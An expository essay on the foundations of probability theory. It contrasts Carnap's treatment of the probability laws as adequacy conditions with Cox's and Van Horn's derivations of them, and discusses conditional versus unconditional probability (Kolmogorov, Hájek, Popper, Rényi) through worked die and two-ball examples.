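# Conditional plausibility as the basic notion: deriving the laws of probability instead of assuming them

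## Two ways to arrive at the laws of probability

Probability theory rests on a few short laws, which people apply to two different things. One is how often an outcome occurs in a long run of trials, such as the share of sixes in a thousand rolls of a die. The other is how strongly a body of information supports a statement, such as how strongly the news that a die has come up odd supports the claim that it shows a 3. Long-run shares obey the laws because each share is a count divided by a total. Degrees of support do not appear to be counts of anything, so we need an argument to show that they should obey the same laws.

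The philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the physicist Richard Cox treated the laws of probability in opposite ways. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap required any acceptable measure of support to obey the laws. In *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961), which grew out of a 1946 article, Cox started from much weaker requirements and derived the laws from them. Understanding the difference requires a little logic and the laws themselves, and a single roll of a six-sided die can illustrate both.

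### Statements about a die

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. The roll of the die has six simple ones, "the die shows 1", "the die shows 2", and so on. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, calls these atomic because they do not break down into simpler propositions. We can build all the others from these with "not", "and" and "or". For instance, "even" is short for "the die shows 2 or 4 or 6".

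"Or" is inclusive, so "odd or below 4" is true of a 1, which is both. Cox's own example is a notice against hunting or fishing, which also covers people who do both. "Not" denies a statement as a whole, without necessarily denying each part, so "not (odd and below 4)" is true of a 5, which is odd but not below 4.

A truth assignment specifies, for each atomic proposition, whether it is true or false. Six atomic propositions have 2⁶ = 64 truth assignments, most of which cannot describe a die roll. In one, the die shows both 2 and 5, and in another it shows no face. Logic alone does not exclude these, because in logic the six propositions are just unrelated symbols. Excluding them requires a further proposition, D, which states that exactly one of the six is true. Only six of the 64 truth assignments satisfy D, one for each face.

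Truth assignments give exact meanings to two notions that everything later depends on. A proposition A is a logical consequence of X if every truth assignment that satisfies X also satisfies A. For example, "even" is a consequence of "the die shows 2". "Not odd" is not, because some of the 64 assignments make both "the die shows 2" and "the die shows 3" true, but it becomes a consequence once D is added to the premises. Two propositions are logically equivalent if exactly the same truth assignments satisfy both, as with "even" and "not not even". "Even" and "not odd" are equivalent only if we assume D. Equivalent propositions make the same claim in different words, and the support for a claim should not change with its wording. Cox's proofs rely heavily on this principle.

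### Query and condition

Logical consequence covers only what the premises prove or rule out. Suppose the die shows exactly one face (call this D) and the roll is odd. Then "not 2" follows, "even" is ruled out, and "below 4" is neither certain nor impossible. A plausibility function is meant to cover these intermediate cases too. It assigns to each pair of propositions A and X a value, written A|X, for how plausible A is when X is taken as given. One such value is the plausibility of "1 or 2" given "odd and D". This definition does not require the values to obey any law of probability, and Van Horn does not even assume that they are numbers.

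We call A the query and X the condition. Every plausibility has both, even when ordinary speech mentions only one. In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gives the example of a die, where the probability of a given face is 1/6 *if* we cast the die. He treats a statement without the "if" as shorthand, acceptable only when the context makes the condition obvious.

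The condition may be false. For example, we can ask how plausible "below 4" is given "odd" even if the die came up 6. But Cox and Van Horn both exclude a condition that contradicts itself, such as "the die shows 2 and does not show 2". A contradiction implies every proposition and its denial, so given such a condition, every proposition would be both certain and impossible.

The words "query" and "condition" avoid an ambiguity in the older vocabulary, where Carnap and Cox use "hypothesis", and even the same letter h, for opposite roles. Carnap writes c(h,e) for the degree to which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h, so his hypothesis is the query. Cox writes i|h for the probability of an inference i on a hypothesis h, so his hypothesis is the condition. Van Horn's terms are "query" and "premise".

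### The two rules

The laws in question come down to two. Write P for a measure that obeys them. The product rule concerns "and":

P(A and B given X) = P(B given X) × P(A given B and X)

The sum rule concerns "not":

P(A given X) + P(not-A given X) = 1

For a fair die, with D as the condition, the probability of "odd" is 1/2. Among the odd faces 1, 3 and 5, two are below 4, so the probability of "below 4" given "odd" is 2/3. By the product rule, the probability of "odd and below 4" is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. A direct count gives the same result, since two of the six faces (1 and 3) are odd and below 4. The sum rule also holds, since "below 3" has probability 1/3 and "not below 3" has probability 2/3, and these add to 1.

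There is no need for a third rule to cover "or". As Cox observes, one can define "or" through the other two words, because "A or B" is equivalent to "not (not-A and not-B)". Working this through the two rules gives

P(A or B given X) = P(A given X) + P(B given X) − P(A and B given X)

and for "odd or below 4" the result is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. The faces are 1, 2, 3 and 5.

These rules relate probabilities to one another, but the only values they fix are those of certainty and impossibility. Suppose a loaded die has probability 1/2 of showing a 6 and 1/10 of showing each other face. "Odd" now has probability 3/10, and "below 4" given "odd" still has probability 2/3. Their product is 2/10, which is the probability of rolling a 1 or a 3. The loaded die satisfies both rules just as the fair one does, so the rules alone cannot justify assigning 1/6 to each face.

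### The textbook order

Most textbooks reach the two rules the way Kolmogorov (1950) did in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, first published in German in 1933. Kolmogorov begins with a set of elementary events, here the six faces, and treats every other event as a set of these, so that "odd" is the set containing 1, 3 and 5. He assigns each event a nonnegative number, its probability, and gives the set of all six faces probability 1. If two events have no face in common, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The sum rule follows directly, since "odd" and "not odd" share no face and together contain all six.

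None of these probabilities has an explicit condition. Conditional probability enters afterwards, by definition, as a ratio:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0

For "below 4" given "odd", this is 2/6 divided by 3/6, or 2/3. Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(B) gives the product rule. Kolmogorov calls the general version a theorem, but it follows from the definition in one line.

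Kolmogorov justifies the axioms by appealing to repeated trials. If in *n* rolls a 1 comes up *m*₁ times and a 2 comes up *m*₂ times, then "1 or 2" comes up *m*₁ + *m*₂ times, and dividing by *n* shows that the shares add up as well. This is quite convincing for shares, but it is less clear whether someone's existing idea of how strongly "odd" supports "below 4" must equal the ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* cautions that the ratio gives "conditional probability" a technical sense, which may not perfectly fit the notion people had beforehand. Defining conditional probability as the ratio gives no reason why the two should agree.

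### Why should support obey the rules?

Cox quotes a passage from John Venn's *Logic of Chance* that lists many sources of uncertain belief, including induction, testimony, memory and long calculation, and suggests that it may be futile to look for one set of laws covering them all. Rules other than these two are also conceivable. For example, one could grade a conjunction by its weaker part. If "odd" has the grade 1/2 and "below 4" given "odd" has the grade 2/3, then "odd and below 4" gets the smaller grade, 1/2, whereas the product rule gives 1/3. People reason this way when they say that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link, which raises the question of what, if anything, is wrong with doing so.

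Carnap's answer starts from logical consequence. His 1945 paper *On Inductive Logic* describes confirmation as partial implication. If e implies h, then h holds in every possible case in which e holds; a degree of 3/4 means that h holds in three quarters of those cases, under some weighting. With one case for each face of a die and equal weights, "odd" supports "below 4" to degree 2/3. Many weightings are possible, however, and Carnap's 1950 book sets out adequacy conditions that any candidate measure of confirmation must meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the first is that the measure satisfy the axioms of probability, so the weakest-link grader fails at the outset. Carnap did argue for the axioms by treating degrees of confirmation as fair betting quotients, but in the system itself the axioms are requirements, and he does not try to deduce them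 from anything weaker.

Cox's two axioms require only that certain plausibilities determine certain others. The plausibility of "odd" must determine that of "not odd" on the same condition. The plausibility of "odd", together with that of "below 4" given "odd", must determine the plausibility of "odd and below 4". Neither axiom mentions multiplication or addition, so the plausibility of "odd and below 4" could simply be the smaller of the two numbers. Cox then uses the fact that "A and (B and C)" is the same proposition as "(A and B) and C", so the method for combining plausibilities must give both the same value. From this, with the help of calculus, Cox derives the product rule and then the sum rule. Using calculus requires assumptions beyond the two axioms. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, points out that the axioms do not suffice without further assumptions, and cites a function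 that Dubois and Prade constructed in 1990, which satisfies both axioms but gives a conjunction the plausibility of its weaker part. Cox's argument therefore depends heavily on what is added to the axioms and on whether the additions are as easy to accept. Van Horn tries to avoid this difficulty by dropping both axioms and starting from features of classical logic.

### What "isomorphic to probability" means

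As Halpern notes, Cox's conclusion is that every reasonable measure of plausibility is *isomorphic* to a probability, not that it is one. This means that some rescaling, which replaces every value by an order-preserving function of it, turns the measure into a function that obeys the product and sum rules. Van Horn calls the original values "probabilities in disguise". Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in a similar way. Three rooms at 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The numbers and the formulas in which they occur differ, but both scales put the rooms in the same order from coldest to warmest, and a fixed formula converts either reading into the other.

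Rescaling plausibility can stretch the scale unevenly, unlike converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A closer comparison is Cox's staircase, whose steepness can be given as an angle or as the ratio of rise to run. Doubling the ratio does not double the angle. Similarly, someone could report the square of every probability. For the fair die, "odd" then gets 1/4, "below 4" given "odd" gets 4/9, and "odd and below 4" gets 1/9. The product rule still holds, since 1/4 × 4/9 = 1/9. The sum rule fails, since "below 3" gets 1/9 and "not below 3" gets 4/9, which add up to 5/9 instead of 1. The squares still rank every pair of statements as the probabilities do, and taking square roots gives back numbers that obey both rules.

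This is why Cox's derivation involves a choice of scale. Any power of the ordinary probabilities satisfies the product rule, and Cox chooses the first power, and 1 as the value of certainty, for convenience. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) calls a rescaling a "regraduation" and needs two, one to reach the product rule and another that preserves it and also gives the sum rule.

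However, some ways of grading plausibility cannot be rescaled into probabilities. The weakest-link grader gave "odd" and "odd and below 4" the same value, 1/2, and any rescaling would keep the two values equal. But by the product and sum rules, the probability of "odd" exceeds that of "odd and below 4" by the probability of a 5. No rescaling can therefore turn these grades into probabilities unless the grader treats a 5 as impossible.

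## What it means for the conditional notion to come first

Carnap assumes the laws of probability and Cox derives them, but both apply the laws to pairs of propositions, a query and a condition. Kolmogorov applies them to single events and then defines conditional probability as a ratio. The choice of which notion is basic is therefore separate from the choice of whether to assume or derive the laws. The two are easy to confuse because Cox departs from the textbook approach on both.

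Several writers start from a conditional notion and assume its laws. Reichenbach gave axioms for P(A,B), the probability that a member of the class A has the attribute B. The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each published axioms for conditional probability in 1955. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys also took the conditional notion as basic in *Theory of Probability*. Swanson's *The Principles of Probability* (2024) constructs a formal logic in which every probability has a condition.

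The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that one can also derive the laws for an unconditional notion, starting from a person's preferences among actions. If you would rather have a prize depend on rain than on snow, Savage infers that you consider rain more probable. He then proves that if your preferences are consistent and extensive enough, exactly one probability function fits them. To find the value of an action, he weights each outcome by the plain probability of the state of the world that leads to it. Easwaran points out in *Conditional Probabilities* that this makes no use of conditional probability.

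| | Laws assumed | Laws derived |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional notion basic | Kolmogorov | Savage |
| Conditional notion basic | Jeffreys, Reichenbach, Popper, Rényi, Swanson | Cox, Van Horn |

Carnap belongs in the lower left cell because his function c(h,e) takes two arguments and he requires it to obey the laws of probability. Reichenbach belongs there too because of his formal calculus. When he interprets P(A,B) as the long-run share of As that are Bs, the axioms follow by arithmetic, but this establishes them only for such shares.

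### Probability as a relation to evidence

The classic reason for starting with the conditional notion, given by Keynes (1921) in *A Treatise on Probability*, is that a proposition can be probable on one body of knowledge and improbable on another. Calling it probable without specifying the knowledge is therefore incomplete. For a fair die, "below 4" has probability 2/3 given "odd" and 1/3 given "even". Keynes compares this to distance, since a town is distant only relative to some other place. When we say it is three miles away, we mean three miles from here.

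The comparison with distance also holds when the evidence changes. After we walk to the town, it is still three miles from where we set out. Similarly, after we find an objection that defeats a theory, the theory is still probable relative to the earlier evidence. We are just now interested in its probability relative to the evidence that includes the objection.

If X logically implies A and X is true, we can assert A and forget about X. But if X only makes A probable, we have to keep track of X, because X together with some further fact may make A improbable. For example, knowing that a fair die landed on an odd number makes it probable that the number is below 4, but also knowing that the number is above 3 rules this out.

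Cox acknowledged that he took this starting point from Keynes. In the preface to his 1961 book, he recalls that the *Treatise* was almost the first thing he read on probability, about thirty years earlier, and that nothing since had made a stronger impression on him. Keynes held that we cannot analyze the relation in simpler terms, and Cox's axioms do not analyze it either.

None of this implies that the conditional notion is basic. Easwaran compares the case to deductive logic, which also studies a relation between premises and conclusions. We can instead present deductive logic as the study of theorems, the sentences that follow from no premises, and say that X implies A exactly when "if X then A" is a theorem. Similarly, we could begin with the support that propositions have on no evidence and recover their support on X by dividing, as Kolmogorov does. This would work even if Keynes were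 entirely right about the role of evidence, provided that division recovers every conditional value we need.

### When the ratio is 0/0

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio formula is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability. Suppose we draw a point at random from the interval between 0 and 1, so that the probability of landing in any stretch equals its length. The probability that the point is 1/4, given that it is either 1/4 or 3/4, seems to be 1/2, since there is no reason to expect one more than the other. To apply the ratio formula, we divide the probability of "1/4" by the probability of "1/4 or 3/4". But a single point has length 0, and so does a pair of points, so we get 0/0, which is undefined. For the same reason, the formula gives no value for the probability of "1/4" given "1/4", which should surely be 1.

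A less even distribution would not help. At most *n* mutually exclusive propositions can each have a probability of 1/*n* or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every positive number is at least 1/*n* for some *n*, so we could write all the propositions with positive probability in a list, but no list can contain all the points of an interval. Most of the points must therefore have probability 0 or no probability at all, unless we allow infinitely small or imprecise values. Hájek argues that these values also cause trouble for the ratio.

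The ratio formula can also fail in cases that do not involve infinity. Suppose a stranger holds a fair coin, and you have no opinion on whether they will toss it. The probability of heads given a fair toss is 1/2. The formula cannot give this value because it requires a probability for the toss, and you have not assigned one.

Hájek concludes that the ratio constrains conditional probability but does not define it. Conditional probability must equal the ratio when both unconditional probabilities exist and the denominator is above 0, but it can still have a value in other cases. If we take conditional probability as basic, we can still express unconditional probabilities, because the probability of A is the probability of A given a tautology. If Hájek is right, the agreement between conditional probability and the ratio in ordinary cases needs a proof, which Cox tries to provide.

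### Replies on behalf of the ratio

The coin example does not persuade Easwaran. Someone with no opinion about the toss could adopt any of many probability functions, and all those that give the toss a positive probability make the ratio 1/2. We can therefore report 1/2 without choosing among them. Hájek answers that this replaces the ratio with a more complicated analysis. Worse, your conditional opinions partly determine which functions count as compatible with your opinions, so the analysis uses the notion it was meant to explain. I find it hard to see how a defender of the ratio avoids this second objection, though it applies only to the ratio as an analysis, not as a rule of calculation.

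Easwaran concedes that conditions with probability 0 are harder to explain away. Scientists routinely consider quantities that might take any value in a range, so it is hard to insist that there are only finitely many possibilities. If we instead replace the two points with short intervals and let these shrink, the ratio depends on the intervals' relative widths. With an interval of width *w* around each point, it is *w*/2*w*, or 1/2, however small *w* becomes. With width *w* around 1/4 and 3*w* around 3/4, it is always 1/4. The uniform distribution doesn't determine which intervals to use. Hájek makes the same point about strips of uneven width that shrink to the equator of a globe.

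Kolmogorov's more systematic answer makes conditional probability relative to an experiment. He requires the conditional probabilities to give the right totals over whole collections of reports, instead of dividing by the probability of a single report. Suppose an instrument reports only that the point is *x* or *x* + 1/2. Giving each member of every such pair probability 1/2 produces the right totals, so the probability of "1/4" is 1/2 when the instrument reports "1/4 or 3/4".

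Now suppose that a different instrument cannot distinguish *x* from 3*x* when *x* is between 1/5 and 3/10, so it too can report "1/4 or 3/4". A stretch of length *L* near 1/4 now pairs with a stretch of length 3*L* near 3/4, so the lower points account for only a quarter of the probability, and the value that gives the right totals is 1/4. The query and the condition are the same as before, but the answer has changed. Strictly, the totals do not even fix the value for any one pair, because changing the value for a single report of probability 0 leaves every total unchanged.

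Defenders of Kolmogorov accept that the value depends on the experiment. Easwaran argues that real applications always come with a set of alternative reports or hypotheses, so we lose nothing by mentioning that set. Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications*, defends the same dependence for the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, a similar puzzle about circles on a sphere. He argues that how a person represents a condition can rationally affect the probabilities they assign, much as someone who doesn't realize that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus can believe something of one and doubt it of the other.

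Cox cannot use this defense, because his A|X depends only on the query and the condition and must stay the same when we reword either of them. Pruss (2011) raises a different difficulty. He describes two random processes that have identical unconditional probabilities, one of which cannot produce the value 1/2. Given that the result is 1/2 or 3/4, the probability of 1/2 is intuitively one half for the process that can produce it and zero for the other. No method that uses only the unconditional probabilities can give both answers. Pruss adds that this matters only for our intuitions about the conditional notion, not for the mathematics of probability.

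### Popper's axioms

If the conditional notion comes first, it needs axioms of its own. Popper's later system, as Easwaran presents it, has six. They hold for all propositions A, B and X, except where they say otherwise:

1. There are propositions C and Y for which P(C given Y) differs from P(A given X).
2. If P(A given Y) = P(B given Y) for every Y, then P(C given A) = P(C given B) for every C.
3. P(A given A) = P(B given B).
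4. P(A and B given X) is at most P(A given X).
5. P(A and B given X) = P(A given B and X) × P(B given X).
6. Either P(A given X) + P(not-A given X) = P(X given X), or P(C given X) = P(X given X) for every C.

Axiom 5 is the product rule, and axiom 6 is the sum rule with an exception, so Popper assumes more or less what Cox sets out to prove. But he proves that certainty has the value 1 instead of assuming it. By axiom 3, every proposition has the same value, *k*, conditional on itself. Popper proves that all values lie between 0 and *k*, and that *k* equals its own square, so *k* is 0 or 1. If *k* were 0, every value would be 0, contradicting axiom 1.

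Popper also derives the logic of "and" and "not" instead of assuming it. He proves from his axioms that "A and B" can replace "B and A" in any probability without changing its value, and that the grouping of a longer conjunction makes no difference. Cox argues in the opposite direction, starting from the logic of grouping and deriving the multiplication rule. Popper's approach suits someone who wants to use probability to explain what the logical words mean, but it doesn't justify the multiplication rule.

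### Contradictions and conditions of probability zero

The exception in axiom 6 is for contradictory conditions. Given "the die shows 2 and does not show 2", every proposition has probability 1 in Popper's system, including the denial of the condition. So if you learn "odd", later change your mind on learning "not odd", and keep both in the condition, you must assign probability 1 to everything.

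Cox and Van Horn have no such values, because they exclude contradictory conditions. Cox also rules out adding a statement to a condition that makes it impossible, since the combination would contradict itself.

In our random point example, "1/4 or 3/4" has probability 0 but is not contradictory. If we admit it as a condition and write *y* for the probability of "1/4" given "1/4 or 3/4", the product rule gives 0 = *y* × 0, which every value of *y* satisfies. Popper's axioms also leave *y* open, and even allow a condition like this one to behave as a contradiction does, with probability 1 for everything. So taking the conditional notion as basic allows the answer 1/2 but does not imply it. Deriving 1/2 requires a further premise about symmetry, which defenders of the ratio definition could also adopt.

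Rényi's system applies to sets and is stricter about conditions, since it specifies in advance which sets may serve as conditions. The empty set may not, and the set of all possibilities need not be among them. For example, we can take the positive whole numbers, allow any nonempty finite set as a condition, and find probabilities by counting. Given that a number lies between 1 and 10, the probability that it is even is 5/10. Without a condition there is no probability that it is even, since we would have to divide by an infinite count. The conditional notion is basic here in the fullest sense, because no unconditional one exists. But this system does not help with Hájek's point, because in his later books Rényi added an axiom requiring every condition to have positive probability given any other condition that contains it. The pair of points and the whole interval therefore cannot both be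 conditions.

Extending conditional probability to every condition short of a contradiction also creates a problem. Easwaran describes two whole numbers, *m* and *n*, drawn independently so that no number is more probable than any other. Given any particular value of *m*, only finitely many values of *n* are smaller, so "*m* is greater than *n*" has probability 0. Given any particular value of *n*, the same statement has probability 1. Its unconditional probability must differ from at least one of these, even though *m* and *n* must each have some value. Kolmogorov's method avoids such conflicts within any one experiment, but its answer depends on the experiment. Easwaran leaves it partly open which notion comes first, because unconditional probabilities determine almost all the conditional ones, but nobody has found a general principle that determines the rest.

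Swanson's logic combines the two approaches. Each basic statement has a set of sentences as its condition, a sentence as its query, and a number between 0 and 1. The logic has nine rules of inference, including an addition rule and a multiplication rule, and Swanson says he does not try to justify adopting these two. He proves that the rules yield exactly the conclusions that hold in all the relevant models, and suggests that this makes them natural. But each model is a probability space of Kolmogorov's kind, in which the number attached to a statement is a ratio of two unconditional probabilities. The proof therefore shows that the rules fit a structure that already obeys the laws of probability, so the system belongs with those that assume these laws.

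## Carnap's method: the laws as conditions of adequacy

Carnap used the laws of probability to test definitions of "degree of confirmation". Many definitions are possible, and he discarded those that violated the laws before choosing among the rest.

### Explication

Carnap called his procedure explication, which means replacing a vague concept from everyday or scientific use with an exact one. With heat, for example, people can sort things into warm and not warm without any theory, compare them as warmer or less warm, and measure their temperature with a thermometer. Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, explains that Carnap took confirmation through the same three stages. First we say that some evidence confirms a hypothesis, then that it confirms one hypothesis more strongly than another, and finally that it confirms a hypothesis to a particular degree.

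Carnap held that an explication is never strictly right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory, because no exact concept can match a vague one perfectly. The exact concept should be similar to the vague one, follow exact rules, help in stating general laws, and be as simple as these other aims allow.

Carnap treats the laws of probability as requirements because "degree of support" has no exact meaning until we define it. If it had one, we could try to prove that degrees of support obey the laws. Instead, we can only propose a definition and check whether the resulting numbers behave as degrees of support should.

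### Two concepts called probability

Before explicating "probability", Carnap had to say whether he meant degree of confirmation or long-run frequency. He called the first probability₁ and the second probability₂. Carnap thought it was futile for Keynes and Jeffreys to dispute with Reichenbach and Richard von Mises, because the first two were describing probability₁, the other two were describing probability₂, and science needs both.

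We have to roll a die to learn how often it shows a 6. But once we have chosen a confirmation function, the meanings of A and X alone determine how strongly X supports A. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a statement such as "X supports A to degree 2/3" is then true or false by logic alone.

Ordinary remarks do not always show which concept the speaker has in mind. Kaneko's example is the remark that a baseball player has a probability of 0.3 of getting a hit this time. Carnap would classify this as an estimate of a frequency, although it sounds like a frequency itself. We make such estimates from evidence, so they depend on probability₁.

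In *Carnap's Foundation of Probability Theory*, the Dutch mathematician van Dantzig (1951) was not convinced by Carnap's example of a man who thinks it very probable that a friend will come by train instead of by bus. The man thinks so because he knows his friend well and expects him to prefer the train, not because the friend usually takes it. Van Dantzig replied that knowing someone well includes knowing how he makes decisions. Perhaps the friend puts comfort ahead of a beautiful view in nine cases out of ten, which is a frequency. The reply shows that the man's evidence may include frequencies. But the man still has to judge how strongly they support a claim about today's journey, and this judgment is what Carnap means by probability₁.

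A degree of confirmation is relative to the evidence we put into the function, so Carnap added a separate rule for using it, that we should take all the available evidence as the condition when deciding what to expect. Van Dantzig doubted that any one formal language could express all that evidence, since scientists keep discovering that facts they had ignored are relevant. This is a serious difficulty for applying the theory, but it doesn't affect the laws, which concern the relation between A and X even when X is only part of what we know.

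### The five conventions

Carnap states the requirements in section 53 of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, under the name "conventions on adequacy". Write c(A,X) for the degree to which the condition X confirms the query A, and exclude contradictory conditions. The conventions are then:

1. **Equivalent evidence.** If X and Y are logically equivalent, c(A,X) = c(A,Y).
2. **Equivalent hypotheses.** If A and B are logically equivalent, c(A,X) = c(B,X).
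3. **Multiplication.** c(A and B, X) = c(B,X) × c(A, B and X).
4. **Addition.** If A and B cannot both be true given X, then c(A or B, X) = c(A,X) + c(B,X).
5. **Maximum value.** The highest value is 1, and a tautology has this value on every condition.

The multiplication convention is the product rule, but the sum rule has to be derived. A and not-A cannot both be true, so by the addition convention their values add up to the value of "A or not-A", which is 1 because "A or not-A" is a tautology. It also follows that no value is negative, since if A had a value below 0, not-A would have a value above 1.

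The two conventions on equivalence prevent a change of wording from changing the degree of confirmation, and the convention on the maximum sets the scale. Someone who grades a conjunction by its weakest part could accept all three and disagree only with the conventions on multiplication and addition, which Cox derives.

Carnap's list could be one assumption shorter, because the convention on equivalent hypotheses follows from addition and the maximum value. Suppose A and B are equivalent and every tautology has the value 1. Then "A or not-B" is a tautology whose two parts cannot both be true, so c(A,X) + c(not-B,X) = 1. But c(B,X) + c(not-B,X) = 1 as well, so A and B have the same value. The shorter list still doesn't explain why we should add or multiply.

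The requirements were not new. Van Dantzig recognized them as the ordinary axioms for conditional probability, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had studied axioms of this kind in 1940. The philosopher Patrick Maher later used a somewhat different list. One of his axioms gives every proposition the value 1 conditional on itself, and another is the sum rule, which Carnap derives from his addition requirement.

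### Building a confirmation function

Carnap's five conventions would be useless if no function could satisfy them all, so he shows how to construct functions that do, starting from a simple formal language.

The language has names for individuals and words for their properties and relations. A state description specifies whether each individual has each property and which individuals stand in each relation. It is a truth assignment written out as a sentence. With one property, there are four state descriptions for two individuals and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten.

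For this to work, the basic properties must be logically independent, so that every combination is possible. The six faces of a die are not independent, which is why the die example needed the extra condition D. Carnap adds no such condition and relies on the meanings of the words in the language, so the choice of words matters. He warned, for example, against having both "warm" and "warmer" as basic terms. Van Dantzig pointed out that "warmer" causes trouble even by itself, since "a is warmer than a" has the form of a basic sentence but is a contradiction.

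Once the language is in place, the construction takes three steps:

1. Give each state description a positive number as its weight, so that all the weights add up to 1.
2. For any other proposition A, let m(A) be the total weight of the state descriptions in which A is true. A contradiction is true in none of them, so its weight is 0.
3. Define c(A,X) = m(A and X) / m(X), for every X that is not a contradiction.

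Carnap calls m a regular measure function and c a regular confirmation function, where "regular" means that every weight is positive. The ratio makes his idea of partial implication exact, since it is the share of X's weight that belongs to state descriptions in which A is also true.

It is easy to check that c meets the conventions. Equivalent propositions are true in the same state descriptions, so replacing one with the other changes neither m(A and X) nor m(X). For multiplication, write out the two factors:

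[m(B and X) / m(X)] × [m(A and B and X) / m(B and X)]

The term m(B and X) cancels, leaving m(A and B and X) / m(X), which is c(A and B, X). For addition, if A and B cannot both be true given X, then no state description compatible with X counts toward both, so the weight of "A or B" is the sum of the two weights. A tautology is true in every state description compatible with X, so its ratio is m(X) / m(X) = 1, and no ratio can exceed 1 because no part of X weighs more than the whole.

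The proof of multiplication assumes that B and X are compatible, since otherwise "B and X" would be a contradictory condition. It also requires m(B and X) to be above 0, which holds because B and X are both true in at least one state description and every state description has a positive weight.

### An example with two balls

Suppose the language has one property, "red", and two individuals, ball *a* and ball *b*. We can give the four state descriptions the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, or choose other weights. The table compares two choices. In its last four rows, the condition X is "at least one ball is red".

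| | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both red | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only *a* red | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Only *b* red | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Neither red | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| c(*a* is red, X) | 7/9 | 5/6 |
| c(*a* is not red, X) | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| c(*b* is red, *a* is red and X) | 4/7 | 4/5 |
| c(both are red, X) | 4/9 | 2/3 |

With the first weights, X has a total weight of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. Ball *a* is red in state descriptions with a combined weight of 0.7, so its value is 0.7/0.9, or 7/9. The sum rule holds, since 7/9 + 2/9 = 1. The product rule also holds, since 7/9 × 4/7 = 4/9, the same as 0.4/0.9.

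With the second weights, X weighs only 0.6. The corresponding calculations are 5/6 + 1/6 = 1 and 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3, so both rules hold again. But all four degrees of confirmation are different, and the conventions give no reason to prefer either set.

Carnap describes a second way to calculate the same values, in which the weights change as evidence comes in. When we learn X, we give weight 0 to every state description that X rules out and divide the remaining weights by m(X). The first set of weights becomes 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 0. The degree to which X confirms a proposition is then the proposition's total weight under the new weights.

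### What the conventions leave open

We can give "*b* is red" any value *x* strictly between 0 and 1, conditional on "*a* is red". If the two state descriptions in which *a* is red have a combined weight of 0.7, we give 0.7*x* to the one in which both balls are red and 0.7(1 − *x*) to the other. The same method works whenever the condition neither implies nor rules out the query. Carnap concludes that the theory of regular functions fixes no values except in special cases where the value is 0 or 1. Otherwise it only lets us calculate further values from those we already have.

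The results that hold for every regular function include most of the classical theory of probability. Carnap lists the theorems of multiplication and addition, and Bayes' theorem, among them. They do not include the principle of indifference, according to which two hypotheses are equally probable if the evidence gives no reason to prefer either. Carnap thought that this principle, in its general form, led to contradictions.

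Carnap considered the same theorems to be the whole mathematical theory of probability₂, because actual frequencies have to be found by observation. Degrees of confirmation, however, are supposed to be a matter of logic, so logic also has to supply their values. In *Logical Foundations of Probability*, he therefore calls the theory of all regular functions "very weak" and looks for further requirements that would single out one function. Van Dantzig complained that readers had to wait until the appendix, after 561 pages, for any progress on this. The complaint is fair to the extent that the conventions and the construction could never have singled out one function, however long Carnap discussed them.

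However, the conventions do settle some comparisons. Carnap worked out when X must support A at least as strongly as Y supports B, whichever regular function we choose. This is always so if X implies A, or if Y rules out B. In the remaining cases, two things have to be true:

- Every state description in which Y and B are both true is one in which X and A are both true.
- Every state description in which X is true and A is false is one in which Y is true and B is false.

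Moving from the second pair to the first can add favorable cases and remove unfavorable ones, but it can't remove favorable cases or add unfavorable ones. The share of favorable weight therefore can't fall, however we distribute the weights. For instance, "at least one ball is red" always supports "both are red" at least as strongly as a tautology does. The two degrees of support are 4/9 and 4/10 with the first weights, and 2/3 and 4/10 with the second.

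But people who all accept the laws of probability could still disagree about whether finding that ball *a* is red should make us more confident that ball *b* is red. With the first weights, the value for *b* falls from 0.6 to 4/7, or about 0.57. With the second, it rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Which notion is basic for Carnap?

Van Horn argues that unconditional probabilities were "more fundamental" for Carnap, although Carnap was mainly interested in conditional ones. Carnap's construction supports this reading because it starts with unconditional weights m and defines c as a ratio of two of them. Van Dantzig similarly described the system as a special case of Kolmogorov's in which the elements are sentences.

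The conventions support the opposite reading. They concern only c, not m. Carnap first introduces unconditional probability a few pages later, defining it through c as the degree of confirmation on a tautology. He does not present the construction of c from m until after this definition. Kaneko considers the measure functions a minor point in Carnap's thinking, which was always about the relation between hypothesis and evidence.

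We can test the two readings by asking whether each function determines the other. Going from c to m is easy. If T is a tautology, we set m(A) = c(A,T), and the multiplication convention gives

m(A and X) = m(X) × c(A,X)

Whenever m(X) is above 0, we can divide by it to get Carnap's ratio. The ratio therefore follows from the conventions, so we do not need to assume it as a definition.

Going from m to c is harder, as Terrence Fine's textbook chapter *Logical (Conditional) Probability* notes about theories of this kind in general. Suppose we give weight 1/2 to "both red", 1/2 to "only *a* red", and 0 to the other two state descriptions. The ratio has no value when the condition is "*a* is not red", because the denominator is 0, but we can add values for this case separately. For example, given "*a* is not red", we could assign 0.9 to "*b* is red" and 0.1 to "*b* is not red". The resulting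 function meets all five conventions, and so does the one with 0.2 and 0.8 instead. Both give the same unconditional probabilities, so the conventions allow confirmation functions with the same m to differ.

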